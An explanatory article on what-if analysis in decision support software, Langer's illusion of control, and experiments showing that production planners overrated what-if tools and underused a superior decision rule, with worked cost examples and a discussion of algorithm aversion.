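# What-if analysis in decision support systems and the illusion of control

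## What-if analysis, decision support and the illusion of control

What-if analysis means changing a model's inputs or assumptions to see what results it predicts. A manager might raise a price in a spreadsheet to see the effect on profit, or a planner might cut a factory's overtime to see the new delivery dates. What-if analysis is common in decision support systems, which are software that supplies data, models or recommendations but leaves the decision to the user. In psychology, the illusion of control is an expectation of success higher than the objective circumstances warrant. From the late 1980s on, researchers compared people who had a what-if tool with unaided decision makers, who had the same basic information but no such tool. In several experiments on production planning, people with the tool thought their decisions were better than the results justified, though experiments on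 other tasks found real gains.

### Decision support systems

*A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992) traces the field to two articles of the early 1970s. In the earlier one, from 1970, John Little began by complaining that managers "practically never use" the mathematical models that management scientists built for business. He proposed a more modest alternative, a set of model-based procedures that a manager could consult to process data and judgements while deciding. The procedures had to be simple, robust and easy to control, among other things.

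A year later Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton introduced the term "decision support system". They sorted decisions by how much of the procedure someone could write down in advance. Working out how much stock to reorder is a structured problem because a computer can apply a standard formula. They considered scheduling jobs across the machines of a workshop often unstructured, because nobody could specify beforehand how to find the problem, draw up the options and pick the best. Decision support was meant for unstructured decisions and for mixed ones, where the computer handles the part that can be specified and a person handles the rest.

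Later writers added many more traits to the definition. Konsynski and his co-authors list ten, including ease of use, user control and help with learning, but treat only two as necessary: the system supports decision makers without replacing them, and it serves decisions that are at least partly unstructured. User control is therefore optional in their definition, although designers aimed for it from the start. Because the person still makes the decision, a good model improves the outcome only if that person draws the right conclusion from it, which matters to anyone testing such a system.

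### How a what-if question works

For example, a shop might buy lamps at $12 each and use a three-line spreadsheet to calculate its monthly profit. The owner types the price into the first line. The second computes monthly volume, assuming that each $1 increase in price loses 25 sales: volume = 1,000 − 25 × price. The third computes profit: volume × (price − 12). The shop now charges $20, and the owner tries three other prices.

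| | Now | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 | $24 | $26 | $28 |
| Volume | 500 | 400 | 350 | 300 |
| Profit | $4,000 | $4,800 | $4,900 | $4,800 |

After three trials, the owner has found the best price in the model, $26, and has seen that profit is lower on either side of it. This is useful because few people could do the sums in their heads.

But it is only as reliable as the 25 in the second line. Suppose that customers are more sensitive to price than the owner assumed, and that every dollar above $20 actually loses 40 sales. At $26 the shop then sells 260 lamps and earns $3,640, which is less than it earned before the analysis. Trying more prices would not have exposed the mistake, because every trial uses the same formula. The owner could also have changed the 25, which is what-if analysis too, but doing so requires some suspicion about which assumption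 is weak.

Companies first ran such questions on large computers using planning languages such as IFPS (the Interactive Financial Planning System). An analyst wrote a budget as a list of readable equations, then asked for a new solution under changed assumptions. Spreadsheets let individuals do the same at their own desks. Konsynski and colleagues give Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, as a popular example of software for building decision support applications, and Microsoft Excel has a menu named "What-If Analysis". More recent research tools are for people who would rather not write formulas. Gathani, Hulsebos and colleagues, in *Augmenting Decision Making via Interactive What-If Analysis*, built SystemD, a visual program that lets business users explore how supposed drivers relate to a result they care about, such as customer retention. With a chat assistant, a user can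 now type the question in plain language and let the software determine which inputs to change. This is convenient, but it may also make the equivalent of that 25 harder to see.

### Langer's illusion of control

The term "illusion of control" comes from experiments on gambling. In *The Illusion of Control*, the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) defined it as an "expectancy of a personal success probability inappropriately higher than the objective probability would ...". She attributed it to people confusing chance with skill. In a contest of skill, it helps to choose carefully, work at the task, size up the opponent and know the materials. Langer predicted that adding the same features (choice, involvement, competition, familiarity) to a game of pure chance would make people more confident, even though their odds stayed the same.

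Langer's sixth study, described by Clark and Wohl (2021) in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, dealt with involvement. Each participant had a lottery ticket with three numbers. Some learned one number a day over three days, while the others learned all three on the day they bought the ticket. On the day of the draw, the experimenter offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a different lottery with an obviously higher chance of winning. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The gradual group was also more confident of winning with that ticket. Involvement therefore affected people's choices as well as their confidence.

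A more famous study, earlier in the series, tested choice. Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers, letting 27 of them pick their own and giving the other 26 a ticket that matched one of the picked ones. When she later asked what they would sell the ticket back for, the people who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. However, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski and colleagues, 2021) and *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) found little or no effect of choice in much larger samples. Both papers varied choice but not involvement.

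Involvement is the factor that matters most for software. Participants in the lottery study were only slightly involved, since they did nothing but receive their numbers. *Illusion of control*, an entry on TheorizeIt, a reference site for theories used in information-systems research, notes that Langer's theory covered both passive and active involvement, and suggests that active involvement may make people even more prone to the illusion. Active involvement means the user's own work on the task, such as entering scenarios or building the model. What-if tools require this work by design. The lamp seller decides which prices to try, types them in, compares the results and chooses one, becoming more familiar with the problem along the way. If Langer was right, each of these steps could raise the seller's confidence whether or not it improved the price.

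The concept of an illusion of control applies less strictly to planning than to lotteries. A lottery player has no influence over the draw, so any sense of influence is an error. A planner does affect costs by choosing one plan over another, although chance events, such as a bad month for demand, affect them too. Clark and Wohl make the same point about poker and sports betting, where players overrate their skill but do have some, so their belief is not wholly illusory. Because planners have some control, a researcher cannot demonstrate an illusion just by showing that they feel in control, and has to measure how well they did and show that they expected to do better.

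### Four things to measure

Studies of what-if tools report several kinds of result, and it is easy to take one for another.

Decision quality is how good a decision was by a standard independent of the decision maker's own opinion. In an experiment, the researcher usually knows the true costs and demand pattern, and can compute what each plan would cost or how far it falls short of the best one. Decision quality is much harder to measure outside the laboratory, because nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out, and a sound decision can still turn out badly by chance.

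Confidence in a decision is how sure the person is that it was a good one, usually measured as a rating or a percentage. Belief that the tool helped is a judgement about the software, which researchers measure with a questionnaire or by observing whether people choose to use the tool again. The two often rise and fall together, but someone can find a tool very useful precisely because it showed them how uncertain the plan was. User satisfaction is also a judgement about the tool. Gathani and colleagues report that business users found SystemD highly useful for testing their hypotheses. This is evidence of what the users thought of SystemD, but it doesn't show whether they went on to retain more customers.

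Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. It applies to a series of decisions, since a single one is either right or wrong. Someone who is 80% sure of each of fifty decisions is well calibrated if about forty prove right. Designers of decision support have treated calibration as a goal in itself. TheorizeIt lists, for example, G. M. Kasper's 1996 paper *A Theory of Decision Support System Design for User Calibration*.

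An invented example shows how the four can diverge. A purchasing manager places 20 orders without a what-if tool and then 20 comparable orders with one. An order counts as right if its cost is within 5% of the lowest possible.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that were right (decision quality) | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Average stated certainty (confidence) | 65% | 85% |
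| "The tool helped me", from 1 to 7 (belief in the tool) | – | 6 |
| Certainty minus success rate (calibration) | 0 points | 20 points |

The manager was right 65% of the time in both rounds but was more certain in the second. As a result, the manager went from being well calibrated to being overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The added confidence can do harm even though the orders were no worse, because people act on it. Suppose a wrong order costs $1,000, and a colleague can check any order for $200 and will catch every error. A manager who is 65% sure of an order expects to lose $350 if it goes unchecked, and so pays for the check. If the tool raises the manager's confidence to 85%, the expected loss appears to be only $150, and the manager skips the check. The true error rate is still 35%, so skipping the check costs an average of $150 more per order than paying for it, or $3,000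 over the 20 orders.

The gap in the last row is a rough measure of calibration. Suppose the manager had been 90% sure of ten orders, of which six were right, and 40% sure of the other ten, of which seven were right. Average certainty and the success rate are both 65%, so the gap is zero, although the manager was off by 30 points in both groups. A proper test of calibration groups decisions by stated certainty and compares each group's average certainty with its success rate. A study that collects only one confidence rating from each participant, at the end, can at most compare averages.

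Users can also underrate a tool that helps them. In *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions*, Lilien and colleagues (2004) ran a laboratory experiment in which business students worked on two cases about dividing marketing resources. They concluded that the results managers get from a good decision support system may be substantially better than the results they see. In the table, this would mean that correct orders rose from 13 to perhaps 17 while certainty stayed at 65%. A user's low opinion of a tool is therefore no better evidence of its quality than a high one.

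### The question, and the person who approves

What-if analysis may help people make better decisions, or it may only make them feel that they do. A person who tries several scenarios can discover that a plan fails under a small change in demand, which examining the plan alone would not have shown as clearly. But that person has also put in work, watched the numbers change with each entry and finished with a plan that looks better than the earlier ones, all of which could raise confidence even if the person discovered nothing. The answer may well differ with the task, the quality of the model and how the person uses it. To find out, a researcher has to compare people who have the tool with people who do not, and measure the quality of their decisions separately from what they say about it.

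Most of the research on these questions has been done with planners, the people who use the tool to make the plan. An approver accepts, rejects or sends back a plan that someone or something else has made. Examples are a finance director who signs off a department's budget and an operations manager who must release a schedule that an AI system has drawn up.

Konsynski and colleagues summarise the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of decision making: intelligence (searching for conditions that call for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice (selecting among them). A planner goes through all three. An approver joins when most of the design is over, usually sees only one option, and may know little about the alternatives that the planner dropped. The two therefore use what-if questions for different purposes. The lamp seller asks "what if I charged $24?"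 to find a better price. An approver who receives a proposal to charge $26 needs to know whether something is wrong with it, so the useful question is closer to "what if we lose 40 sales per dollar instead of 25?"

An approver is less likely than the planner who built the spreadsheet to know where its guesses are. If the approver tests the plan with the same model that produced it, the answers will repeat the model's errors and seem to confirm the plan. But the approver has also done less of the work and has less of a stake in the result, so if active involvement feeds the illusion of control, the approver should be somewhat protected from it. It is hard to say from first principles how much of that protection remains once the approver starts entering scenarios too.

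Accuracy alone is also an inadequate measure of decision quality here, because it counts all errors equally. Suppose two approvers review the same 20 plans, of which 15 are sound and 5 have a serious flaw. The first approves everything and is right 15 times. The second sends back four of the flawed plans and four of the sound ones, and is also right 15 times. Both are 75% accurate, but the first lets five bad plans through, while the second lets only one through and causes four needless delays. Which approver did better depends on how much harm a bad plan does compared with a delay.

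## Production planning with and without a what-if tool

What-if analysis became one of the most widely used features of decision support software without much evidence that it helped. In *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis*, Davis, Kotteman and colleagues (1996) reviewed experiments on decision support in general. Computer help led to better decisions in some experiments and worse ones in others, and often made no difference. The researchers asked why what-if analysis was still so popular, and whether people overestimated how much it helped.

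*User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness* (1994), by Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann, reports two experiments. In the first, 45 working managers who were taking an evening MBA planned production for 24 periods with a what-if tool and for 24 periods without one. The second compared the tool with a decision rule, a fixed formula that turns the available data into a recommended decision.

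### The cost formula

The managers had to decide how many workers to employ and how much to produce. Each period's cost was the sum of three parts:

cost = 64.3 × (old workforce − new workforce)² + 0.8 × (5.67 × new workforce − production)² + 0.02 × (inventory + production − demand − 320)²

The first part is the cost of changing the workforce, which is the same for hiring and dismissing. The second compares production with what the workforce would make at 5.67 units per worker. Producing more means overtime, and producing less leaves workers idle. The third is a penalty for ending the period with more or less than 320 units in stock.

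In a sample screen from the tool in Davis and Kottemann's article, a planner raises the workforce from 525 to 550. Production and demand are both 3,419 units, and inventory is 14. The formula gives the following costs.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring 25 workers | 64.3 × 25² | $40,188 |
| Producing 300.5 units more than 550 workers normally make | 0.8 × 300.5² | $72,240 |
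| Ending 306 units below the inventory target | 0.02 × 306² | $1,873 |
| Total | | $114,301 |

The total matches the one on the screen.

Because the formula squares each gap, hiring 50 workers at once costs four times as much as hiring 25, so it is usually cheaper to hire in steps. The three parts are also weighted very differently. A gap between production and normal output costs 40 times as much as a gap of the same size in inventory. On the sample screen, producing 14 fewer units and selling the 14 in stock instead would have cut the overtime part by about $6,600 and raised the inventory part by only $175.

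Few people would notice this by looking at the formula, but anyone with the tool could discover it by entering a slightly lower production figure. In this respect the experiment was a favorable test of what-if analysis. The tool calculated costs with the same formula that determined the true cost of a plan, unlike the lamp seller's spreadsheet, which contained a wrong guess about customers. If users still chose badly, the cause had to be something other than the formula, such as their assumptions about demand, how far ahead they looked or which plans they thought of trying.

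### How a correct model can still mislead

The tool's screen covered three periods. An invented case, calculated from the formula, shows why that matters. Suppose the factory starts with 525 workers, demand starts at 3,419 units and rises by 50 each period, and production always equals demand. One planner raises the workforce to 550 and keeps it there. Another immediately raises it to 603, enough to make 3,419 units without overtime. A third raises it gradually, to 565, 590, 605 and then 610. The table omits inventory cost because inventory stays at 14 under all three plans and costs the same in each.

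| Total cost by the end of | 550 throughout | 603 throughout | Gradual hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | $112,000 | $391,000 | $140,000 |
| Period 2 | $211,000 | $393,000 | $192,000 |
| Period 3 | $339,000 | $401,000 | $213,000 |
| Period 4 | $501,000 | $419,000 | $225,000 |

Someone who compares only the first two plans on a three-period screen will prefer 550 workers, which is cheaper by about $62,000. One period later, that plan is more expensive by about $82,000. The figures on the screen are correct, but they end just before the cost of too much overtime exceeds the cost of hiring.

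Gradual hiring is much cheaper than either, and the savings appear within three periods. But a what-if tool evaluates only the plans that someone enters. A three-period plan consists of six numbers, a workforce and a production figure for each period, so trying just five values for each number would mean 15,625 combinations. A person will try a tiny fraction of them. If those are all variations on a constant workforce, the best of them will look like a good plan even though gradual hiring would cost much less.

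The example exaggerates in one way, since a planner can change the workforce every period and would not have to keep 550 workers while overtime mounted. But a planner who minimized only the current period's cost each time would still choose workforces of 547, 566, 582 and 596, and would spend about $285,000 over the four periods, 27% more than under the gradual plan. The calculation shows how such a tool can mislead someone, but it isn't evidence that the managers in the experiment made this mistake.

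Some experimental evidence suggests that the number of periods in the model matters. In *The effect of planning horizon on the effectiveness of what-if analysis*, Kottemann and Remus (1992) gave one group a what-if model covering a single period and another group a model covering several, while a control group had neither. As predicted, the group with the longer model did significantly better in the long run than the group with the one-period model. Both groups did better than the control group in the short run but, to the researchers' surprise, worse in the long run.

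The hiring example can explain why a one-period model would help at first and do harm later. It explains less well why people with a multi-period model also eventually did worse than people with no model. Perhaps even the longer model did not look far enough ahead, or people who could see projected costs paid too much attention to them. In either case, a what-if tool may have opposite effects at different times, so an experiment that reports only total cost could show little difference between having the tool and not having it.

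### What the managers achieved and what they believed

In Davis and Kottemann's first experiment, every manager worked both with and without the what-if tool. Some had the tool for the first 24 periods and others for the last 24, so practice at the task could not favour either condition on average.

The managers' costs averaged $2.68 million with the tool and $2.87 million without it. The difference, about 7%, was not statistically significant. Of the 45 managers, 26 had lower costs with the tool and 19 had higher costs. The managers also took longer when they used it.

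The managers' opinion of the tool was much more favourable. Of the 45, 39 believed it had helped them, and 36 (80%) still believed so after seeing their results. Of the 19 who had done worse with the tool, 14 (74%) still rated it helpful. How well managers did with the tool seems to have had little effect on whether they thought it helped.

A manager who did worse with the tool had some grounds for not blaming it. Each manager could compare only two runs of 24 periods, one with the tool and one without. Someone who had the tool first may still have been learning the task, and could reasonably attribute the higher cost to inexperience. Varying the order corrects for this in the group's average but not in an individual's results. The same reasoning applies to the managers who did better with the tool, some of whom presumably improved through practice. If everyone had taken this into account,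 more of them should have ended up unsure, but only three fewer managers believed in the tool after seeing their results than before.

The managers may have said that the tool helped for a simpler reason than an illusion of control. They had worked both with and without it, and could probably guess that the researchers were interested in the comparison. People tend to assume that software exists because it is useful, so a manager with no clear evidence either way might well say that it helped. This would not make the belief any more accurate. The answers are also about the value of the tool, so they cannot show how well calibrated the managers were about their plans.

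### How much the cost figures rule out

Costs varied too much from one manager to another for these results to show that the tool made no difference to the managers' decisions. The standard deviations, which measure this spread, were $6.7 million and $4.8 million in the two conditions, while both averages were below $3 million. Because costs in this task cannot be negative, a spread that large means that a few managers had very high costs, which raised the averages.

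Because the cost formula squares workforce changes, a manager who changed the workforce by 200 people in one period would pay $2.57 million for that decision alone, nearly as much as the average manager paid over 24 periods. Reversing the change in the next period would cost the same again. A few such mistakes, whether from poor judgement or a typing slip, could hide a real difference between the two conditions or create a false one.

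A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. If a manager's cost with the tool was unrelated to the same manager's cost without it, the interval extends about $2.5 million on either side of the observed saving of $190,000. The tool might have reduced the average cost by as much as $2.7 million, almost the whole cost of working without it, or increased it by as much as $2.3 million. The interval is narrower if managers who did well in one condition also tended to do well in the other. With a correlation of 0.5, it would extend about $1.8 million on either side, still more than nine times the observed saving.

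The article's t value suggests an even wider interval, but the article prints two versions of it. A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, the amount by which that difference would typically vary by chance. Values beyond about 2 in either direction normally count as significant. Davis and Kottemann give t as .019 in the text and .109 in the table. The first would imply a standard error of $10 million, but with 45 managers and these standard deviations it cannot be much more than $1.7 million. The second implies about $1.7 million, so .109 is almost certainly the intended value and .019 has two digits swapped. If .109 is correct, the interval is about $3.5 million either way. The misprint affects how precise the result appears to a reader who works backwards from t, but it doesn't affect the article's conclusion, because neither value is close to significant.

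The experiment was far too small to settle the question by comparing average costs. Costs varied so much that Davis and Kottemann would have needed something like 15,000 managers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of $190,000. With 45, the smallest saving they had an 80% chance of detecting was about $3.5 million. That is more than the average manager spent without the tool, so they could have missed the savings from even a very good tool.

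Counting managers is more informative here than averaging their costs, because a count gives a disastrous plan no more weight than a slightly bad one. The 26 managers who did better with the tool make up 58% of the group (95% interval about 43% to 71%). A useless tool would produce a split like this quite often, since about half the managers would do better with it by luck, but a tool that helped a clear majority could produce it too. The whole interval is well below the 87% of managers who at first believed that the tool had helped them.

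The experiment's firmest result is that the managers believed in the tool far more than their costs could justify. The experiment did not establish the tool's true effect. A tool could give everyone a slight advantage and still leave 19 managers with higher costs, if practice or an unlucky decision outweighed the advantage for them. Those managers would have been right that the tool helped, but they would have had no reason to think so from their results.

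### Two related experiments

*What-if analysis and the illusion of control* (Davis, Kottemann and Remus, 1991) reports a simulated production scheduling task in which a what-if tool improved performance for about half the participants and worsened it for the rest. All but one of them believed that the tool had helped. Participants received feedback on how their decisions had turned out, but the mistaken beliefs persisted even when that feedback showed worse performance with the tool. Davis and colleagues cited research linking people's acceptance of software to how well they think they perform with it, and concluded that people might keep using what-if analysis to their own disadvantage.

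If the tool had no effect on anyone, about half of the people would still do better with it. Nearly everyone who did the task twice without any tool would do better on one attempt than on the other, so if a researcher picked one of each person's attempts at random and labelled it "with the tool", about half would appear to have improved. The result is therefore not evidence that the tool helps some people and harms others. If it did, an employer could try to find out who benefits and give the tool only to them. To establish that, a researcher would have to test each person several times with and without the tool and see whether the same people kept improving. The same applies to the 26 and 19 managers in the later experiment.

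The 1991 participants seem to have been a different group from those 45 managers, because all but one believed in the tool, compared with 39 of the 45. If so, at least two studies have found that most participants believed in the tool. But the two studies share a type of task and two authors, so this is weaker support than a replication by an unconnected team.

Both studies compared each person's performance with the tool to the same person's performance without it. *Computer-Assisted Decision Making* (Kottemann, Davis and Remus, 1994) instead used a between-subjects design, in which each participant works under only one condition. This helps in studying belief because participants are less likely to notice what the researchers want to compare, so their confidence is less likely to reflect a guess about the purpose of the experiment. However, the design cannot show how a given participant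 would have done under the other condition, and differences in ability between the two groups can obscure the effect of the tool.

Later accounts of this experiment contradict each other on its main result. Mathiyalakan (2008), in *An Examination of Decision Confidence and Illusion of Control*, wrote that people with the what-if tool expressed high confidence but performed significantly worse than people without it. Davis and colleagues (1996) summarized this experiment together with the one on the 45 managers, and reported that what-if analysis had no significant effect on decision quality, although participants considered it significantly more effective than working unaided.

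The 1996 version is more likely to be correct, because Davis and Kottemann were describing their own experiment only two years after publishing the results. It also fits the original article's warning, quoted by Mathiyalakan, that people may keep using what-if analysis "despite lack of actual performance advantages". Researchers who had found significant harm would probably have said so more directly. The two versions may disagree because the group with the tool did somewhat worse, but not by a statistically significant amount.

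Taken together, the 1991 and 1994 experiments failed to show that the what-if tool improved decisions, but they did not show that it significantly worsened them. A company therefore still needs better evidence on whether the tool works, whereas significantly worse decisions would have been a reason to withdraw it from planners. The strongest sign of harm comes from the 1992 comparison of planning horizons, where it appeared only in the long run.

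### Time spent and scenarios tried

Davis and colleagues reported in 1996 that people in the 1994 experiments took significantly longer with the what-if tool than without it. Their summary omits the number of scenarios people tried, so the only indication of how much work the tool involved is time, which is a rough measure. One manager might spend an extra ten minutes entering 30 plans, another entering three and studying the results, and a third learning how the software works.

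Counting the plans each manager tried would help answer both questions the experiments raise. If managers who tried more plans had lower costs, that would suggest the tool worked for people who used it thoroughly. If they had the same costs but more faith in their plans, that would suggest trying scenarios raises confidence without improving decisions. However, people who find the task difficult may try more plans, which could distort either result, so a better experiment would assign people a number of scenarios to try.

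What people enter probably matters as well as how often they enter it. In the hiring example, a planner could enter 20 constant workforce sizes between 540 and 560 and learn almost nothing after the first few. Entering the gradual plan once would save far more money, and entering a higher figure for future demand would show how soon 550 workers become too few. Logging each entry could have distinguished these uses, which timing alone cannot do.

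The extra time also leaves the cause of the managers' belief uncertain. They used the tool both to enter plans and to view predicted results, and Davis and colleagues acknowledged that either activity could have raised the managers' confidence. Entering plans may have made them feel more in control, which would fit Langer's idea about active involvement, or seeing good outcomes on a screen may have made those outcomes easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

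## A what-if tool against a simple decision rule

In the first of Davis and Kottemann's two 1994 experiments, managers without the what-if tool had to plan unaided. The second experiment offered a much stronger alternative to the tool, a decision rule. All 52 participants, who were MBA students, had the tool and also saw the rule's recommendations. They could have copied these every period, but on average they spent 14 times as much as the rule would have.

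### How the rule works

The rule has two formulas, one for each decision:

production = 0.5 × next period's demand + 0.3 × demand a period later + 0.2 × demand a period after that − inventory + 320

workforce = production / 5.67

The 320 is the inventory target from the cost formula. The 5.67 is the number of units a worker normally makes, so a planner who follows the rule pays nothing for overtime or idle workers. Suppose the factory has 300 units in stock and expects demand of 3,400, 3,600 and 3,500. The weighted demand is 3,480, so the rule gives 3,500 units and 617 workers, which a planner can work out on a pocket calculator.

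The rule saves money mainly by smoothing production. After the first period, inventory depends on the rule's own earlier decisions. If demand turns out as expected, substituting those decisions into the formula gives:

production = 0.5 × last period's demand + 0.2 × this period's + 0.1 × next period's + 0.2 × demand a period after that

Under the rule, production is an average over four periods, so it changes less than demand does. Suppose demand is 3,400 units in every period except one, when it is 3,700. A planner who matches production to demand hires 53 workers and dismisses them a period later, which costs about $360,000. The rule spreads the changes over five periods, which costs about $73,000.

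Even so, a planner could beat the rule by keeping the workforce constant and selling the extra 300 units from stock. Low stock would then cost $1,800 a period, or about $43,000 if it lasted 24 periods. In principle, someone with a what-if tool could have discovered this.

### What the students did and thought

Davis and Kottemann varied whether students saw the results that the rule would have achieved. They also varied the description of the rule that students read, which was either neutral or said that the rule had "outperformed 90 percent of your peers". Combining these variations gave four groups.

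The students' average cost was $6.60 million, about 14 times the $0.47 million it would have been if they had followed the rule. A few disastrous games may have raised that average, as they did among the managers in the first experiment, so the gap may have been smaller for a typical student.

The students also rated the what-if tool against the rule, on a scale where 2 meant no difference and lower numbers favoured the rule. Those who had not seen the rule's results considered the two about equally good, with an average rating of 2.1, while those who had seen them averaged 1.5. They had learned that the rule was better, but they did not use it more, and their costs were not significantly lower. The description had no effect.

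A rating near 2 is understandable from students who had read only the neutral description, since they had no evidence about the rule. It is harder to defend from those who knew the rule had beaten 90% of their peers. Unless they had reason to think they were in the best tenth, they should have expected the rule to do better than they would. They may have doubted the claim or overestimated their own planning.

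The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of either the feedback or the description. If the groups were equal in size, 26 students saw the rule's results and 26 did not. With groups that size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.8 standard deviations.

### Trackers, myopics and the cost of switching

Davis and Kottemann distinguished "trackers" from "myopics". "Tracker" fits a planner who changes production and workforce to follow each rise and fall in demand, and "myopic" fits one who chooses whatever costs least now. Tracking is expensive, as with the 53 temporary workers, and so is myopia when demand keeps rising, as in the earlier hiring example.

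A student who recognised the problem halfway through the game could not start saving money simply by adopting the rule. The workforce it recommends does not depend on how many workers the factory has now. This works well for someone who has followed the rule from the start, because their workforce is already close to the recommended level, but a student who has planned differently may have to make an enormous change in a single period.

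The sample screen described earlier, with 525 workers and 14 units in stock, shows how expensive this can be. If demand stays at 3,419 units, the rule sets the workforce first at 657, to make up the missing stock in one period, and then at 603. The table compares the rule with two plans that match production to demand and leave the stock low.

| Total cost by the end of | Period 3 | Period 9 |
|---|---|---|
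| Keep 525 workers | $475,000 | $1,425,000 |
| Follow the rule at once | $1,308,000 | $1,308,000 |
| Hire 26 workers a period until there are 603 | $223,000 | $234,000 |

Switching to the rule costs $1.3 million, nearly three times what the students would have spent on the whole game had they followed it from the start. Switching does not become cheaper than keeping 525 workers until the ninth period. A student who tested the rule on a three-period what-if screen would have seen that it cost $833,000 more than doing nothing, and would have had good reason to reject it.

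This may be why students came to favour the rule without using it more. A student could believe that the rule would have been better from the start and still think it was too late to switch. The table also shows that hiring in steps towards the workforce the rule will eventually recommend costs less than either alternative, even within three periods. The what-if tool could have helped a student find that plan, but only if the student thought of using that eventual workforce as a target instead of simply accepting or rejecting the rule's current figures.

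### Two objections

The task suited the rule because its costs depended on squared gaps, and with such costs a formula that adds up weighted demand and inventory can come close to the best possible plan. Davis and Kottemann also chose a rule they knew performed well. A real planner may face costs that no one has written down, unreliable demand forecasts or a supplier about to go on strike. The 14-fold difference therefore does not indicate how much a company would gain by replacing its planners with a formula. It does show that people can fail to recognise a much better method when one is available.

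A more serious problem for judging what-if analysis is that every student had the tool. Without a group that had only the rule, the experiment cannot show that the tool made students neglect the rule. Perhaps trying out scenarios made them too confident in their own plans, but they might equally have ignored the rule if they had planned with pencil and paper.

Research on forecasting makes the second possibility quite likely. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one, especially after seeing the statistical one perform. They do so even after seeing it beat the human, because they lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic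 to human judgement, though the preference is weaker when the alternative is their own estimate. Planners are in that position when they choose between a rule and their own plan.

### Feedback in a larger experiment

Davis and Kottemann (1995), in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, tested feedback and description with 157 participants. Those who received neither underestimated the decision rule's usefulness and performed far worse than the rule. Feedback comparing each participant's total performance with what the rule would have achieved substantially increased how useful people thought the rule was, how much they used it and how well they performed.

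Describing the rule's benefits had a weaker and less consistent effect. Participants who read the description did not rate the rule as significantly more useful, but they followed it more on two measures. The description improved performance only among participants who received no feedback. Davis and Kottemann therefore recommend describing a rule's benefits mainly where nobody can provide the comparison.

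Feedback changed only opinions in the 1994 experiment, but in 1995 it also changed behaviour. The simplest explanation is sample size. With 157 people divided about equally, the researchers could reliably detect effects a little over half as large as those detectable in the earlier experiment. How they presented the feedback may also have mattered. Either way, the later experiment is better evidence about feedback, and it weakens any suggestion that people will ignore a rule no matter how clearly they see its advantage.

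It also appears to conflict with the finding that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it perform. One difference is the size of the advantage: a forecasting model may be only somewhat more accurate than a person, whereas a planner who sees a 14-fold difference in cost can hardly attribute it to luck. Errors are also easier to see in forecasting. When a model predicts that a student will score in the 60th percentile and the student scores in the 85th, the error is obvious. A recommended workforce of 617 has no correct answer to compare it with, so the planner sees the rule's total cost but not its individual errors.

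Feedback doesn't reliably help, though. *Determinants of feedback effectiveness in production planning* reports four experiments that gave participants different kinds of feedback on the outcomes of their production plans. How much the feedback helped depended partly on what participants knew and how well they could solve problems, since knowing that a plan was expensive is of limited use to someone who can't work out why.

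Descriptions may also work better when they address a specific doubt. In five experiments with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people relied more on algorithms labeled as "learning". Unlike a claim about beating 90% of one's peers, this label addresses the common belief that humans are better than algorithms at learning from mistakes.

### Letting people adjust the algorithm

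In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave people some control over a better method instead of using feedback to persuade them that it worked. In their first study, 288 participants predicted how 20 high school seniors had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each. They could also rely on a statistical model, and knew that its predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to choose between the model and their own judgement before starting, and more accurate predictions earned more money.

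Some participants could use the model only if they accepted every prediction unchanged. Others could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule 10 of the 20 completely. A second study repeated the comparison with a ranking of US states by airline passengers, and a third varied the size of the permitted adjustment. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered replication with a new task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals.

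| Share who chose the model | No adjustment allowed | Some adjustment allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Maths test, first study | 32% | 73–76% |
| Airline passengers | 47% | 75–77% |
| Maths test, third study | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bicycle rentals (Bohlen and colleagues) | 51% | 74% |

The amount of control people had over the model's predictions hardly affected whether they chose the model. In the third study, 71% chose it when they could change its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% did when the limit was 2. People also made smaller changes than they were allowed to, averaging 5 percentiles with the limit of 10 and 1.3 with the limit of 2.

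Because more people relied on the model, the groups that could adjust it usually predicted more accurately, even though individual changes often made its predictions worse. The kind of limit on adjustments mattered more than its size. In the airline study, people who could change 10 predictions by any amount did no better than those who could change none. They chose the model much more often, but their large changes undid some of the benefit. A cap on each adjustment prevents changes that large.

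The limit would also prevent a large correction by someone with information the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies which found that experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced errors, while their small ones were unnecessary. The best limit therefore depends on whether people have useful information that the model lacks, which participants in the maths task did not.

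### Satisfaction without better performance

The fourth study examined what people thought after using the model. For the first ten predictions, the 818 participants had no choice of method. Some had to accept the model's predictions, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and others could use them as freely as they liked. Both groups with some control were more satisfied than the group without it. But they were not significantly more confident that their method had performed well, so at this point control had not clearly created an illusion.

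Participants then learned their average error. Only those who had been unable to adjust the model became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although they had done slightly better than those with control. People who had some control responded less to evidence about performance, like the managers who still believed in the what-if tool after seeing their costs.

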